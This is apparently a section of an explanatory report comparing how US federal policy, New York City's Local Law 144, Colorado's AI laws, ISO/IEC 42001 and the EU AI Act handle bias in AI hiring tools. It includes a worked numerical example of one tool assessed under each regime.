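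In December 2026, the Education Department also withdrew its guidance on AI bias, one of 118 documents it rescinded together. Klein (2026), in *Trump Administration Scraps Biden-Era Guidance on AI Bias in Schools*, writes that the guidance addressed potentially problematic uses of AI in teaching. Modan (2026), in *Education Department rescinds 118 guidance documents*, quotes the department calling the documents "outdated, inconsistent, or unnecessary" and reports that it wanted to curb federal micromanagement. Another rescinded document explained that schools could investigate racial disparities without breaking civil rights law. The department objected that this document promoted diversity, equity and inclusion as a political preference.

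The administration sees comparing group outcomes as part of the problem. An Education Department spokesperson told Ma that earlier governments had effectively coerced schools into disciplining pupils differently by race to equalise results, and that this had made classrooms unsafe. The worry is reasonable for any organisation that a regulator judges by its numbers. A school under pressure to suspend fewer pupils from one group could ignore misconduct by some pupils that it would punish in others.

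But a legal test with a second and third stage doesn't require equal numbers. A school could defend a disproportionate rule by showing that it needs the rule, or replace it with one that works as well for everyone. Abandoning disparate impact also creates a particular problem for AI, because software has no intentions and its developers may not have thought about race or sex. For example, one algorithm showed an advertisement for science careers to fewer women because it was minimising costs, without anyone having to intend that result. If only intentional discrimination counts, the women who missed the advertisement would have little basis for a complaint, however large the gap.

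Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991, so an executive order cannot remove it. Rejected applicants can still sue employers on their own, but this will be harder without federal investigators, because the evidence is usually in records that only the employer or its software supplier holds.

### New York City's Local Law 144

New York City took a much narrower approach to bias in hiring that is easier to check. Local Law 144 covers software that employers or employment agencies use to help decide whom to hire or promote. According to N'dure's *NYC Local Law 144*, the city enacted the law in December 2021 and began enforcing it in July 2023. Employers must commission an independent audit of each tool every year, publish a summary, and give candidates ten business days' notice before using the tool. Fines start at $500. The research institute Data & Society's *Response to New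 York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection* calls the law one of the first in the world to require an independent bias audit of algorithms.

Under the city's rules, the auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two. For a tool that selects candidates, this is a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group, the same calculation as in the federal four-fifths rule. But the city sets no minimum ratio. An employer whose ratio for women is 0.4 complies with Local Law 144 once it has published that figure, although women could use the figure to sue under other laws.

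For a tool that gives scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 55 of the men and 45 of the women score above the median. The ratio of the women's share to the men's is 45/55, or 0.82. If the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers, of whom 16 are men and 4 are women, then women are a quarter as likely as men to get an interview, but the auditor would still correctly report a ratio of 0.82.

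The audit leaves out much of what the other definitions cover. It includes no ratio for age or disability. The auditor doesn't have to check whether the people the tool rejects could have done the job, so a tool that chose candidates at random would get excellent ratios. The auditor also doesn't have to find out why a gap exists, whether recruiters follow the tool's advice too readily, or who decided not to apply.

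These omissions result partly from making the law enforceable. Two auditors with the same records should calculate the same ratio, but they could easily disagree about whether a tool is unfair. The city has still had trouble enforcing even this limited requirement.

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published an audit of the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, the city agency that enforces Local Law 144. His staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 instances of potential non-compliance, while the agency had found one, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). The law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective", citing poor handling of complaints and inaccurate reviews of compliance. Timko and Schmidt's *NY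 State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* adds that the agency did little proactive enforcement and reviewed employers' bias audits inadequately. The agency has agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

The 17 instances are suspected violations of the law by employers and don't show whether their tools were biased. They also can't be used to calculate the overall compliance rate, because nobody knows how many employers use such tools. In a summary that 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reposted, the Comptroller's office said the agency struggled most when employers neither disclosed their use of AI nor posted an audit. Applicants then often don't know that software has screened them, so they have no reason to complain.

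The law's wording adds to the difficulty because the law covers a tool only when it substantially assists or replaces a person's judgement, and employers make the first decision about whether theirs does. A company that expects an embarrassing ratio could conclude that its recruiters rely mainly on their own opinion, and publish nothing. Fines start at $500, so it might think the risk worth taking.

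### Colorado's two laws

Colorado adopted a broad definition of bias in 2024 but later abandoned it. Senate Bill 24-205 would have required companies to take reasonable care to prevent "algorithmic discrimination", which it defined as unlawful differential treatment or impact. Companies would also have had to run risk-management programmes and assess the impact of their systems, according to the law firm Constangy's *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law*. Legislators postponed these duties from February to June 2026.

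They never took effect. According to CFO Dive, Elon Musk's xAI sued to block the act, arguing among other things that "algorithmic discrimination" was unconstitutionally vague. *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) reports that a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement on 27 April 2026. The governor signed a replacement in May.

The criticism that the 2024 act was vague had some basis, since courts apply no uniform test for disparate impact and a company could not have known in advance what gap between groups would be too large. But employers already faced the same uncertainty under existing discrimination law, and the act required only reasonable care from them.

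The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027 in areas such as employment, lending and housing. It requires companies to tell people when they use software that materially influences such a decision, but it doesn't require them to prevent algorithmic discrimination. If the result is unfavourable, the company must explain the software's role within 30 days. The person can then ask to correct wrong data and to have someone reconsider the decision, "to the extent commercially reasonable".

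Some of this matches what the ACLU wanted from NIST in 2022, which was a way to correct false information and contest decisions. The law also addresses over-reliance on software, which NIST counts as a human bias. The reviewer must have authority to change the decision, must look at the primary evidence, and must not "default to the system output". But the right to correct data does not extend to predictions or scores. A fruit picker could correct a wrong income figure, but not a score that was too low because the software undervalued seasonal work. The Electronic Privacy Information Center's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* criticises the loss of the duty of care and other safety requirements.

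Individual rights of this kind can reveal an error in one case more easily than a pattern. Suppose a bank rejects 200 fruit pickers because its software undervalues seasonal work. If ten of them ask for a review and all ten succeed, the other 190 remain rejected, and the law does not require the bank to look for them. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the new duties, and the legislature budgeted for an additional 0.4 of a full-time employee. The attorney general must normally allow 60 days to correct a curable violation.

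The 2024 act would have given some legal protection to companies that followed NIST's risk framework or ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI. Neither appears in the new law, and complying with it is no defence to a claim under another law. Companies remain liable under Colorado's existing discrimination law, with liability divided between the developer and the deployer according to fault. A contract cannot shift all of that liability to the other side. A supplier that follows NIST's advice may still find its records useful in court as evidence that it took care, but they don't make it immune from liability.

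### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate shows

ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for establishing, maintaining and continually improving an AI management system, according to AI Standards Hub. This system is a set of policies and procedures that cover, for example, who approves a new model and how the company records complaints. An outside body certifies a company after checking that it has these procedures and follows them, though a supplier may advertise the certificate as proof that its software is responsible.

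A certificate is therefore evidence about the company more than about its products. It suggests that someone is responsible for assessing risks and the effects of AI on people, and that the company reviews its own work. This is useful to customers because a bias is more likely to last if nobody at the company has the job of looking for it.

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate doesn't show that an auditor tested the hiring tool for bias, or that the tool would pass such a test. A certified supplier could record that its tool selects women at half the rate of men, judge the difference acceptable and still sell the tool. A better tool could come from a small supplier with no certificate. The certificate may also cover only some of a company's activities. ISO/IEC 42001 is not a harmonised standard under the AI Act, so it creates no presumption that a tool satisfies Article 10. A careful customer would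 ask to see the certificate's scope, the groups that the supplier tested and the results.

### One hiring tool, three assessments

Suppose a supplier sells the same hiring tool to the bank's offices in New York and Dublin. The tool reads loan adviser applications and recommends people to interview. The supplier trained it on the bank's past decisions, in which managers turned away most applicants with an employment gap of more than a year.

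In New York, 500 men and 500 women apply. The tool recommends 200 of the men (40%) and 180 of the women (36%), so the ratio for women is 0.90. Suppose no other group that the auditor must consider has a ratio below 0.85. The bank publishes these figures, which look good.

Of the 1,000 applicants, 80 were once out of work for over a year because of illness or disability. The tool recommends 8 of them (10%) and 372 of the other 920 (40%), so their chance of an interview is about a quarter of everyone else's. The New York auditor does not have to calculate this difference, and the bank's records may not show who the 80 people are.

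An assessment under the AI Act should find the problem. The supplier, as provider, has to examine the training data for biases likely to lead to prohibited discrimination, and EU law forbids disability discrimination in employment. The supplier could write 200 fictional applications, copy each one with a two-year gap added, and run both sets through the tool. If the tool recommends 80 of the originals but only 20 of the copies, the gap is the cause. Because this test works with fictional applications, the supplier would struggle to argue that it also needs real applicants' health records under Article 4a.

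The tool should fail the assessment unless its provider can justify the penalty for career gaps. However, providers of hiring software carry out this assessment themselves, without an outside body. A provider that read "unwanted" too literally might pass its own product because the bank had always preferred unbroken careers.

A reviewer following NIST's framework, which NIST is revising, would probably find the same fault and look further into its causes. If the bank's personnel manual tells managers to reject people with gaps, that would be a systemic bias. The training data have a statistical bias because they don't show how well the rejected people would have done the job. Recruiters may give the tool's recommendation too much weight if they see it before they read an application, which would be a human bias. NIST also specifically tells organisations to consider disability. But its framework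 is voluntary, so the bank could record the risk, decide it was tolerable and keep using the tool.

Suppose the supplier removes the penalty for gaps and has the tool give more weight to a certificate in lending law. The revised tool recommends 30 of the 80 people with long absences (37.5%) and 350 of the other 920 (38%), so the two rates are almost equal. But more men than women hold the certificate, so the tool recommends 220 men (44%) and 160 women (32%), and the ratio of the women's rate to the men's falls to 0.73.

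| | First version | Revised version |
|---|---|---|
| New York audit | Looks good: the ratio for women is 0.90, and there is none for disability | Looks worse: the ratio for women is 0.73 |
| EU assessment | Should fail, unless the supplier can justify the penalty for gaps | Passes only if advisers need the certificate |
| NIST-style review | Finds a harmful bias, which the bank may fix or tolerate | Finds less harm to disabled people, but a new gap to investigate |

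Whether the revision is a mistake depends on the certificate, although the New York figures would make it look like one. If the law requires the certificate for advising borrowers, the bank has a strong defence to a claim of disparate impact in New York or indirect discrimination in Dublin. If new advisers could earn it in their first month, the defence is weak, because the bank could train people after hiring them.

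A reviewer following NIST's approach would also ask why fewer women have the certificate. Perhaps most applicants already work in the bank's branches, where managers choose who may take the course during working hours and have mostly chosen men. The supplier could not learn this from the applications or correct it by changing the tool, but the bank could open the course to all its staff.
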